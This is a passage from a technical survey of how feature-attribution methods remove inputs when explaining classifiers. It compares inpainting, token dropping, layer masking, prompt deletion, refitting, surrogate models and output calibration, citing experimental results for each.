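| Original bird | 92.3% |
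| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

One study of bird classification concludes that inpainting removes the bird's features more effectively than blurring or greying, which leave its shape visible. The comparison with blurring is convincing. Accuracy is harder to interpret when comparing the other fills, because it also falls when a fill merely confuses the classifier. This may be why noise lowered accuracy the most. Even a perfect fill should not reduce accuracy to zero, because a classifier may legitimately use the background. Open sea, for example, makes some species more likely than others. Nobody knows how many birds the classifier would identify from perfectly filled backgrounds.

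Chang and colleagues used the opposite criterion. They hid random pixels in 1,000 images and treated a higher probability for the original label as a sign of a better fill, reasoning that random gaps shouldn't remove the object. The inpainter and an autoencoder did best. The two criteria are compatible, since a good generator should leave out a bird that is completely hidden but restore one that is missing only a few pixels. It is less clear what the generator should do when a mask hides half of an object.

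### When the generator restores the object

In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, covering part of a freight car with a grey square lowered their classifier's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. When an inpainter filled in the missing part of the car instead, the probability fell less. If the same happens at every position of the square, each part of the car gets an importance near zero, even though the prediction depends on the car. Similarly, if we remove "good" from "The film was good and I loved every minute", a language model will probably put back "good" or "great".

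The same problem occurs in tabular data. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the model uses only x₁, but conditional fill-in gives x₁ a leave-one-out importance of only 0.2 because x₂ nearly determines it. The Shapley value is larger, at 1.1, because the formula also compares subsets from which x₂ is missing. Hiding a whole object in an image has a similar effect, because the inpainter then has no visible parts from which to complete it.

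However, a generator can add more new content when the hole is large. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to redraw part of a picture so that the picture fits the classifier's second most likely label. The method redraws at most half of the picture, because with larger holes the model often simply adds another object.

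*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* trains one network to rebuild the whole input from the selected features and another to rebuild it from the features that were left out. Both training objectives reward rebuilt inputs for which the classifier makes its original prediction. This encourages the networks to restore evidence for the original label whenever the available features leave the label uncertain, so their completions are not a fair sample of the values the missing features could have had.

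A written prompt can stop an inpainting model from restoring the object that was removed. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs of an Alaskan bay. They prompted Stable Diffusion to replace the seals in 44 photographs with background such as ice or water, and in 36 of them the network no longer detected any seal. They also pasted the original seals onto 15 other backgrounds, including offices and deserts, and the network missed them in only 6.4% of the 660 composites. Together, these results are good evidence that the network responds mostly to the seals and not to the ice.

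But this measures the effect of replacing a seal with ice, not the conditional v(S). On an ice floe crowded with seals, a seal-shaped hole most likely contained a seal, so conditional fill-in would usually put one back. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues chose a replacement that suited their question, much as one chooses a baseline.

### Whether restoration is an error

Defenders of conditional fill-in can reply that restoring the removed feature is often correct. If the visible parts of a freight car fully determine the hidden part, hiding it removes no information, and the expected output should stay the same. Frye and colleagues say that conditional Shapley values represent a model's dependence on the information in each feature, not its "algebraic dependence", which is how the feature enters the formula. These values can therefore credit features that the model ignores.

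Conditional fill-in suits someone who wants to know how much a prediction would change if a feature were unknown. For example, a hospital may want to know whether it can stop paying for a blood test used in a risk score. If the other measurements closely predict the test's result, conditional fill-in will correctly show that the expected score hardly changes without it, while marginal fill-in, which ignores those measurements, could make the test look indispensable.

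The reply fails if we want to know what the network responds to. Suppose one hospital has many pneumonia patients and puts a metal marker in the corner of its X-rays, and a classifier has learned to predict pneumonia from the marker alone. An inpainter trained on the same X-rays may recognise the hospital from the image's contrast and draw the marker back in. The marker then gets an importance of about zero. An auditor who relied on this score would miss that the classifier will fail on X-rays without markers. Replacing the marker with plain background would reveal the problem.

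Even for the first question, the generator must restore the object only as often as it is likely to be there, given the remaining features. Suppose a car would fill a certain hole in 70% of cases, and the classifier's output is 0.83 with the car and 0.01 without it. The correct average is 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.58, so hiding the car lowers the output by 0.25. An inpainter that always draws the most probable content would restore the car every time, and the output would not drop.

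### Errors of the generator

When a generator makes a mistake, the classifier's response to that mistake becomes part of the attribution. Agarwal and Nguyen kept the birds in 50 photographs and had an inpainter fill in the backgrounds, but it added feathers and beaks there. If a classifier still predicts a bird after such an edit, it may be responding to the original bird or to the added feathers and beaks.

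FIDO's search for a small set of sufficient pixels relies on this kind of background filling, so Agarwal and Nguyen recommend searching for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction. Chang and colleagues had rejected that search because it tends to find artefacts, small changes that happen to fool the classifier. An investigator therefore has to choose between requiring the inpainter to fill more than it can fill well and using a search that is prone to artefacts.

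A similar ambiguity arose in the seal study when Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried to turn seals into boats. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a plausible boat, and the network labelled half of those boats as seals. They suggest that the network confuses the textures and outlines of boats and seals. The edited boats may also have kept something of the seals' shape, since they filled seal-shaped holes. Two similar-looking edits could give opposite results. The study used a fixed random seed, which lets others reproduce the images but doesn't show how much the results vary between draws.

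A generator can be tested by hiding the same region in many test images, filling it in each image with a random sample from the generator, and running the classifier on the originals and the completed images. If the generator is correct, both sets have the same distribution, so the classifier's average output must be the same for both. An average tumour probability of 0.30 on original scans and 0.22 on completed ones would prove that the generator is wrong. Equal averages don't prove that it is right, because errors can cancel. The region must also be chosen without looking at the image, because a bird-shaped hole reveals that a bird was there, and most generators don't take that into account.

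### Rare cases and cost

Generators are least reliable for unusual inputs, which are often the ones people want explained. For a 25-year-old with a systolic pressure of 190, the empirical method may have only a few similar records to copy from, and the Gaussian method extends a trend learned mostly from older patients. The image generator Stable Diffusion also fails on some finely distinguished classes, so Cohen and colleagues restrict their test to classes it can draw. Chang and colleagues accept that the quality of their explanations can't exceed that of the generator, but they expect this limit to rise as generators improve.

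The amount of computation depends on how many subsets the explanation needs. Exact Shapley values for ten features require 1,024 subsets, so with 1,000 completions for each, explaining a single prediction takes about a million runs of the model. On a census dataset with 14 features, which has 16,384 feature subsets, TabPFN took three days to explain 162 predictions, and a slightly more accurate tree-based regression took 35 days. Sampling subsets reduces the computation but adds noise.

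Occlusion needs far fewer subsets, but generating images is slow. Agarwal and Nguyen slid their square over 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions. Their inpainter takes 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, so one completion for each position takes about 15 minutes per photograph. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a speed for Stable Diffusion equivalent to 8.6 seconds per image, at which the same work would take more than ten hours. That speed dates from 2022 and newer versions are faster, but Aghakishiyeva and colleagues still advise using inpainting selectively, for example to investigate a detector's failures, rather than routinely.

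## Leaving part of the input out of the computation

Every removal rule so far replaces the missing feature with something else. Some networks don't need a substitute because they accept inputs of varying length, so an investigator can leave out a word or an image patch altogether.

### Dropping a token or masking its attention

A convolutional network slides small filters over a grid of pixels. A 3 × 3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine weights and adds up the products. Skipping the products for missing pixels gives the same sum as setting those pixels to zero, so omission is equivalent to a zero baseline here, as it was when we deleted a column of W in the first section.

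A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes a set of tokens instead. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each token carries a position code, which records where the patch or word was. In every layer, the tokens exchange information through a step called attention, in which token i receives

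Σⱼ wᵢⱼuⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here uⱼ is the information that token j passes on, and sᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. The weights add up to 1 however many tokens there are. Suppose exp(s) is 5, 3 and 2 for three tokens, which gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If we drop the third token, the other weights become 5/8 = 0.625 and 3/8 = 0.375. A grey patch in its place would still have a score and receive some of the weight.

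An attention mask gives the same result without shortening the list. It sets the third token's scores to minus infinity, so that exp(s) is zero. Setting the token's weight to zero after the division is not enough, because the other two weights would stay at 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.8.

Dropping a token and masking it produce the same output if the remaining tokens keep their position codes, the mask applies in every layer, and the final prediction doesn't use the masked token. If only the last layer is masked, earlier layers will already have passed the token's information to the others. Not all studies of transformers use these operations. In its tests on models that process images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs image regions and replaces words with a padding token. The padding token is itself a substitute input unless an attention mask hides it.

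Deleting a token before the network assigns position codes shifts every later token. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" moves "good" from fifth place to fourth, whereas an attention mask leaves it in fifth. If a vision transformer numbers its patches row by row, deleting the first patch moves the first patch of the second row to the end of the first row. For images, one should therefore drop tokens only after adding the position codes.

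For text, an attention mask leaves a gap in the position numbering that may never have occurred in training, while deletion joins words that were not neighbours. In tests by Hase and colleagues, the attention mask did better than deletion on classifiers trained on complete texts. But someone who uses a language model through a service that accepts only text can't set an attention mask and has to delete the words.

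### Blackened patches compared with dropped tokens

Saachi Jain and colleagues tested token dropping in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by comparing ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million weights, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet, then removed increasing numbers of 16 × 16 patches from 10,000 validation images, blackening the patches for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the ViT. They removed patches in three different orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. For both networks, they estimated salience roughly with a gradient-based map from a ResNet-50.

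When a random half of the patches was missing, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated on a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The ViT's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes, much as they were for complete images. Jain and colleagues measured this spread by the entropy of the labels, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the fraction of images that receive label k. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally common and zero when every image gets the same label. Like the KL measure, it depends only on the total number of images given each label.

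They therefore also counted how often the prediction for an image changed. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, while the ViT mostly kept its predictions after losing large parts of the image. Keeping a prediction is right when the missing patches are unimportant, but it is not always a good sign, since a network that ignored its input would never change its prediction.

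For the predictions that did change, they measured how closely the new label was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Two breeds of dog are close together in it, while a dog and a crossword puzzle are far apart. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the ResNet's new labels had little to do with the original, while the ViT's remained related to it. In one example, the ResNet relabelled a flatworm as a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, whereas the ViT at worst called it a sea slug.

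This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal rule. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blackened patches for the ViT, which still showed much less bias than the ResNet. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Part of the advantage therefore comes from using a transformer, and the results don't show how much dropping tokens would help another transformer.

### Agreement across eight colours

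The same paper examined how LIME, the additive-model method from the first section, scores patches. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per image and repeated the procedure with eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the top-ranked patches by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. The ResNet's explanations agreed little more than random ones did, while the ViT's were identical for all eight colours.

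The ViT's explanations agree perfectly because token dropping never uses the baseline colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are correct. Random scores generated from a fixed seed would agree just as well, and so would the ResNet's explanations if everyone used black. The disagreement among the ResNet's explanations is more informative, because it shows that the choice of colour largely determines which patches look important. Token dropping removes that arbitrary choice, but an explanation can still be wrong for other reasons, and varying the colour will no longer help to find them.

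Better evidence comes from a test that the ViT could have failed. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how often the prediction changed. They tested each network with its own explanation, the explanation for a copy trained from a different random seed, the explanation for the other architecture, and random scores. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. The ViT's changed fastest with its own explanation and next fastest with its copy's, while the ResNet's explanation and the random scores had little effect. The ViT's explanations therefore contain information about that particular network. However, the test dropped tokens, as LIME had, so it shows only that the explanations predict what the network does with shortened inputs, which may differ from how it uses those patches in a complete image.

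### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to bring the advantages of token dropping to convolutional networks without retraining them. Their method, layer masking, keeps track of the hidden region through the whole network:

1. Start with the image and a mask, a grid with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one.
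2. Set the hidden cells to zero. Give the hidden cells next to the visible region the average of their visible neighbours, and continue outwards until this border is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the layer's filters.
4. Update the mask. An output cell counts as visible if its filter covered at least one visible cell.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the later convolutional and pooling layers.
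6. When the network averages over the whole grid near the end, include only the visible cells.

The border in step 2 prevents a sudden jump from image values to zero, which would strongly activate filters that detect edges. The calculation does not use the values of the hidden pixels.

The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over all fractions of hidden patches.

| Order of hiding | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
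|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

Hiding random parts of the image with black or grey patches damaged the model's predictions more than hiding the most important parts first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered patches look like a maze or a crossword, while the most important parts tend to form one connected block. With layer masking, hiding the most important parts first did more damage, as expected. This is more convincing evidence for the method than its higher accuracy alone.

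Most of the improvement depends on the border. Averaged over several ways of dividing up the image, accuracy was 0.56 with the border but 0.45 when the hidden cells stayed at zero in every layer, barely above the 0.44 for grey. Because layer masking fills in made-up values near the edge of the hole, much as a crude inpainter would, it is not a pure omission.

Another aim was to hide an object without revealing its outline, because a black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked objects exactly along their outlines in images that the network had classified correctly. They then cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner of the image. Of the three methods, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact masks and the highest with the rearranged ones. The low accuracy suggests that layer masking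 reveals less of the object's shape, but the high accuracy may only mean that it disturbs the network less in general.

They also computed LIME explanations for 512 images, using layer masking, grey patches or black patches to remove parts of the input, and then greyed out the 20 patches that each explanation ranked highest. Accuracy fell to 33% with layer masking, 61% with grey patches and 70% with black patches. Greying out patches in the test should have favoured the explanations made with grey patches, so this is good evidence for layer masking.

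Layer masking does not suit every network. Some training recipes cover parts of the images with grey, and simple grey patches usually work better for networks trained this way. With random patches hidden, EfficientNet's average accuracy was 0.661 for grey and 0.561 for layer masking. Investigators should check what images the network was trained on before choosing a method.

### Whether a shortened input is still familiar

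Omission formally solves part of the problem from the first section. A transformer can compute an output for an incomplete input, so v(S) is defined without choosing a baseline. But if the transformer was trained only on complete images, the training data barely constrain those outputs. Two transformers could agree on every complete image and disagree once half the patches are missing. The Shapley value also requires v(∅), the output for an image with no patches, which is almost arbitrary after such training. As the next section explains, built-in support for missing values can even increase missingness bias.

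Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, they claim that an image with a discarded token stays within the model's "natural input space". They illustrate this with eight partly hidden images that vision transformers classified correctly and a ResNet-50 did not. Jain and colleagues provide stronger support by retraining both their networks with half of the patches missing. Retraining greatly changed how often the ResNet's predictions flipped but hardly affected the ViT, which suggests that the ViT already handled such inputs well. However, counting flipped predictions misses shifts in probability that leave the label unchanged.

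Kang and colleagues dropped each of the 196 tokens in turn and recorded the fall in confidence. They divided the largest fall outside the box that people had drawn around the object by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the network relies on the background. For 26,317 images that three versions of the transformer ViT-B/16 all classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 after ordinary supervised training and 0.35 after DINO, which trains without labels. Some of the highest ratios came from images with watermarks.

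These ratios need careful interpretation because the largest of many values tends to be larger than the largest of a few. If a box covers 20 patches, the other 176 have many more chances to produce the top score, even if all the scores are noise. In the supervised model, the average ratio was 0.88 for boxes of up to 40 patches and 0.51 for boxes of more than 120. Some of that difference may be due to chance rather than greater reliance on the background. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their scores against known cases of spurious correlation.

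Removing one patch at a time also misses information that several patches share. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) removes patches cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. This can reveal a patch that matters only after a similar one is removed, but finding ten patches this way takes 196 + 195 + … + 187 = 1,915 runs.

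Removing a whole object still leaves evidence of it in the surroundings. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) dropped every token that covered an object and asked three models that process images and text, including Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2, whether the object was in the picture. The table shows how often the models answered yes for photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The cue in the table is something that often appears with the object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.

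| Photographs | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Object's tokens dropped | 35–40% | 15–16% |
| Object never there | 14–22% | 2–4% |

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on the shortened images because such inputs were unfamiliar. That may be part of the reason, but the two groups of photographs also differ in content. The shortened images had all originally contained the object, so what remained probably included more evidence of it, such as a shadow or a person reaching for it. If we want to know what the model would predict with the object out of sight, "yes" may even be a reasonable guess.

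The shape of the removed region can also be informative, even when a transformer drops the tokens for that region. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, which together reveal which patches are missing. A network could in principle use them to recognise the outline of a removed hydrant, although only at the resolution of the patches. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore go too far in writing that dropping tokens would make a transformer completely insensitive to the shape of the mask.

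### Deleting text from a prompt

Language models accept prompts of almost any length, so deleting text often produces an ordinary input. If a prompt contains ten retrieved passages, removing one leaves a normal prompt with nine. Removing a single word is riskier. Deleting "good" from "The film was good" leaves an incomplete sentence, and deleting "not" from "The film was not good" reverses the meaning instead of withholding information.

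*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual leave-one-out score for a passage cᵢ:

sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

where Y is the model's original answer, C is the set of passages and X is the question. If deleting a passage lowers the probability of the answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage scores ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The score can also be negative, because irrelevant text can get in the way. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), a model answered questions that draw on two passages much better when it received only those two than when it also received distracting ones.

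Scoring every token of a 10,000-token prompt this way takes 10,000 runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the scores with a number of runs that depends on the acceptable error, not the prompt's length. Their guarantee assumes that the model's response to removals is stable in a certain mathematical sense, and they tested the method only on a small retrieval task. ContextCite, described in *SelfCite* (2025), works with whole sentences. It omits a random set of sentences in each of at least 32 runs, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a weight for each sentence.

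Deleting a passage also moves the passages after it. *PICASO* (2025) tested leave-one-out on Mamba-2, a language model that reads text in sequence instead of using attention. The scores identified relevant passages better when the researchers combined the passages in a way that ignores their order than when they joined them end to end. The paper attributes the difference to biases from the arbitrary order.

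To measure how much of an effect comes from shortening or rearranging the prompt, one can delete an irrelevant passage of similar length from the same place and compare the two changes. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) included this control, a sham deletion, for 59 of its 64 cases and ran each version three times. It used only cases in which the key passage had already made the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so its effect sizes wouldn't apply to ordinary prompts.

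Deletion is least informative when the model can produce the answer without the deleted text. If a passage gives the year of a battle and the model learned that year in training, removing the passage may not change the output, whether or not the model used it. The same can happen if another passage repeats the year.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory instead of from the retrieved passages. They replaced a date in all the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false date, and from memory if it repeated the original. In six models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers came from memory.

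They then tested whether leave-one-out scores could distinguish the two kinds of answer. They measured AUROC, the probability that the scores correctly rank a randomly chosen pair with one answer of each kind, so guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out reached only 0.54 to 0.67. The average rose to 0.79 when they compared the model's predictions with and without all the passages, at the disputed date rather than over the whole sentence.

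The labels in this test are open to dispute. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory rose from 4.6% to 16.3% when the false date was 120 to 200 years off instead of two to five. A model that answers from memory when the date is absurd may still have relied on the passage when the date was correct. Abbas and colleagues also caution that even their best signal measures the knowledge stored in the model rather than the information it used to answer.

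## Retraining the model, training a surrogate or correcting the outputs

If a network's outputs for incomplete inputs can't be trusted, an investigator can change the model instead of the values that replace the missing features. The most drastic change is to train a new network for every feature, and the mildest is to divide the existing network's outputs by a constant. Each change produces a different model, and the explanation then describes that model, which may not be the one the investigator wanted to explain.

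### Refitting without the feature

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a new model f₋ⱼ on the same data without feature j and compares its loss with that of the original:

LOCOⱼ = (1/N) Σ [ L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Hooker and Mentch recommend this method because neither model receives a substitute value, so it needs no removal rule and involves no extrapolation. They also describe a variant that shuffles the column before refitting, so that the new model has the same number of inputs as the old one and differs only in that the shuffled column is useless.

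For a linear model, it is possible to work out exactly what refitting does. Let x̂ⱼ be the value of feature j that a linear regression predicts from the other features. The refitted model then computes

f₋ⱼ(x) = β̂₀ + Σ β̂ₖxₖ + β̂ⱼx̂ⱼ

where the sum runs over the remaining features. This is the original model with x̂ⱼ in place of xⱼ, because the other coefficients change to make up for the missing feature as far as they can. The average squared error rises by β̂ⱼ² Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ). In the ten-feature simulation, x₁ would score 0.083 if it were independent of x₂ and 0.017 at a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling conditionally on the other features gives about twice as much, because the randomly drawn value adds variation of its own.

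Hooker and Mentch compared shuffling a feature with and without refitting the model, using a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature seemed important without refitting but quite unimportant when they refitted the forest after shuffling, probably because the season and the month carry much of the same information. They warn that an analyst who chose features by the scores without refitting might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

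LOCO measures what a new model can learn without a feature, not how the existing network uses it. If two columns hold the same body temperature and the network uses only the second, LOCO gives the second column a score of zero because a new network can use the first, even though corrupting the second column would make the existing network fail. In the earlier example of a hospital that wants to stop paying for a blood test, LOCO is the right measure if the hospital will train a new model without the test, and conditional fill-in is better if the hospital will keep the old one.

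With neural networks, the score also includes chance differences between training runs. If the loss varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of 0.028, which could hide a small effect. Averaging ten networks of each kind reduces this standard deviation to 0.009 but requires ten times as much training. Computing Shapley values would require training a model for every subset of features, which is feasible for the ten features of the drug-use survey but not for an image.

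### The argument from random seeds

Instead of training one model per feature, an investigator can train a single model on data that includes incomplete inputs. A common argument for doing so is that when an output falls after a feature is removed, the cause could be either the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak. They reply that, for a given trained network, the output clearly changed because the features were replaced. Training on such inputs might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different network.

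Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what people expect of an explanation. A reader who learns that the word "good" was important will assume that the network learned from its training data to treat "good" as evidence. This is mostly true on ordinary inputs. But on inputs unlike the training data, such as the lone mask token in the earlier example, the output depends largely on the random seed and on what they call the model prior, meaning the assumptions built into the model before training. The importance score then reflects these too. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned" because it doesn't convey the kind of information people expect.

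Suppose ten copies of a classifier, trained from different seeds, all give a sentence a 0.95 probability of being favourable. With one word masked, their outputs range from 0.30 to 0.90, so the word's importance, measured as the drop in probability, ranges from 0.05 to 0.65. If the copies agree on all ordinary sentences, this variation doesn't come from differences in how they learned to process the word. Each score still correctly describes one particular copy, but that matters only if the copy will be given masked sentences in use.

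### Counterfactual training

The remedy that Hase and colleagues propose is to include incomplete inputs in the training data, which they call counterfactual training. For each batch of training texts, it works as follows:

1. For each text, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.
2. Choose that share of the tokens at random and remove the others, using the same removal rule that the explanations will use.
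3. Add the shortened text to the batch with the label of the original, which doubles the size of the batch.
4. Update the network's weights on the whole batch as usual.

The tokens are removed at random because choosing them with an explanation method could take hundreds or thousands of runs for every training text.

For BERT on the SNLI task, counterfactual training raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 percentage points. The differences between removal rules nearly disappeared, although the zero embedding was still 2.23 points worse than the attention mask when 80% of the tokens were missing. On complete texts, counterfactual training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

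The explanations' scores also changed. One score, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the predicted label's probability when the explanation's tokens are removed. The table shows it in percentage points, averaged over several choices of how many tokens to remove. Hase and colleagues found the explanations by trying many random sets of tokens and keeping the set with the best score.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
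|---|---|---|
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 35.3 | 22.2 |

They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores of the ordinary networks. If a network responds erratically to missing words, a search will easily find some set of words whose removal sends the probability to zero. But the table compares different networks, and the lower scores alone can't separate this effect from another that could also explain them. A network trained on texts with most words missing has learned to predict from whatever words remain, so removing a few may really change its output less.

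After counterfactual training, the explanation describes the new network. This is no drawback if people will use the new network, and the loss of 0.7 points of accuracy is small. But if a bank has already refused loans with the old network, explanations from a retrained one do not account for those refusals. The method also does not guarantee that explanations no longer depend on the seed, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge.

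### Surrogate models and the conditional average

If the original network has to stay as it is, the investigator can train a second one, a surrogate g, to predict the first one's output from incomplete inputs. At each training step, one takes a complete record x, computes f(x), hides a random set of features, and adjusts g so that its output for the remaining features is closer to f(x). The surrogate of Frye and colleagues minimises the squared error

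L(g) = E[ (f(x) − g(x_S))² ]

where the average runs over records x and random subsets S.

Suppose three patients have the same blood pressure and smoking status but different ages, and f gives them risks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With age hidden, all three look the same to g, so it must give them the same output. An output of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.027, while 0.3 would have 0.067. In general, let m be the average of f(x) over all inputs that share the visible values x_S. Then, for those inputs,

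E[ (f(x) − g(x_S))² ] = E[ (f(x) − m)² ] + (m − g(x_S))²

The first term on the right does not depend on g, and the second is zero only if g(x_S) = m. The ideal surrogate therefore outputs the average of f(x) given the visible features. This is the same result as conditional fill-in, but the surrogate gives it without generating any completions. For a classifier, one can instead minimise the cross-entropy −Σ f(x)ₖ ln g(x_S)ₖ, where k runs over the classes, and the best output is again the conditional average.

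The equation also shows why one can compare surrogates by their squared error on new data without knowing the true conditional average. In the earlier comparison on the drug-use survey, the surrogate came very close to the minimum.

The proof assumes that the choice of hidden features is unrelated to their values. Some explanation methods train the predictor together with a selector, a network that chooses which features to show it. Senetaire and colleagues cite work showing that the selector can then pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of features. For example, it could show a pixel on the left for every cat and one on the right for every dog. Hiding features at random prevents this.

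### How to tell the surrogate that a value is missing

A surrogate with a fixed number of inputs still needs a value for each missing feature. If that value is zero, the surrogate may treat a missing feature as a real zero. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.9, the model outputs x₁. For a person with x₂ = 2, the ideal surrogate outputs 0.01 if x₁ is known to be 0.01, but 1.8 if x₁ is missing. If zero stands for a missing x₁, the output must therefore jump from 0.01 to 1.8 as x₁ goes from 0.01 to 0. Senetaire and colleagues point out that neural networks have difficulty approximating such jumps.

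One proposal is to replace the removed features with a constant that never occurs in the data. Senetaire and colleagues tested constants from −10 to 9 on simulated records with 11 normally distributed features, five of which mattered. Both accuracy and the selection of important features became much worse outside the range from −1 to 1. It is safer to give the surrogate a separate list of which features are missing, or to use a transformer with an attention mask.

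### Surrogates that learn from labels, and a surrogate for vision transformers

EVAL-X, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021 for judging explanations, is trained on the true labels y instead of the original model's outputs. Training keeps each feature with probability ½ and minimises −ln g(x_S)_y. The ideal output is the probability of the label given the visible features, which doesn't depend on the original network. If a network ignores smoking but smoking predicts strokes, EVAL-X's output will still change when smoking is hidden. Hase and colleagues object that scores from a separate evaluation model may not be faithful to the model that made the prediction.

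Ian Covert, Chanwoo Kim and Su-In Lee used a surrogate in their 2022 method for estimating Shapley values in vision transformers. They fine-tune a copy of the transformer with random attention masks until its outputs for partly hidden images match the original's outputs for complete ones as closely as possible. They then train another network, the explainer, to produce an attribution φᵢ for every patch, with the loss

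E[ (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ)² ]

Here v is the surrogate's output, the sum covers the patches in S, and subsets are drawn in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. This is KernelSHAP's regression, except that one network learns to solve it for all images. After training, explaining an image takes one run of the explainer instead of hundreds or thousands of runs of the classifier.

The masks used in training should match the subsets the explanation needs. If each of 196 patches is kept with probability ½, about 95% of the masks keep between 84 and 112 patches, and the surrogate will almost never be trained on an image with only ten visible patches. Shapley values weight every subset size equally, so Covert, Kim and Lee first draw the number of visible patches uniformly and then choose which ones to show.

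An explanation based on a surrogate describes the original network's outputs on real inputs, together with the correlations in the data. The surrogate learns nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs, so if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the functions x₁ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ would have identical surrogates. Like conditional fill-in, a surrogate could also hide a classifier's reliance on the metal marker in the X-ray example if the rest of the image reveals the hospital. And since g(x) may differ from f(x) even when no features are missing, the attributions may not add up to the prediction they are supposed to explain. An investigator should check how much g(x) and f(x) differ.

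### MCal: correcting the outputs of a frozen network

MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, leaves the network's weights alone and corrects only its final scores. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b

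where W is a table of numbers and b a list of constants. For m classes this comes to m² + m numbers, or 20 for the four classes of their brain scans.

To fit W and b, they take clean inputs, record the label k that the network gives each one, mask some of the features, and minimise the average of

−ln pₖ, where p is the list of probabilities computed from Wz + b

The loss is therefore low when the corrected prediction for a masked input agrees with the original prediction for the clean input. It is convex in W and b, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Each fit took at most five seconds.

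Suppose that hiding half the patches raises the "healthy" logit of every scan by 1.5. A scan with a tumour might then have logits of 2.0 for "healthy" and 1.2 for "tumour", which gives "healthy" a probability of 0.69. Subtracting 1.5 from the "healthy" logit leaves 0.5 and 1.2, which gives "tumour" a probability of 0.67. The size of the shift usually depends on how much is hidden, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate calibrator (a pair W and b) for each masking rate. They used 16 rates for images and 10 for text and tables. When computing an explanation, one applies the calibrator for the nearest rate.

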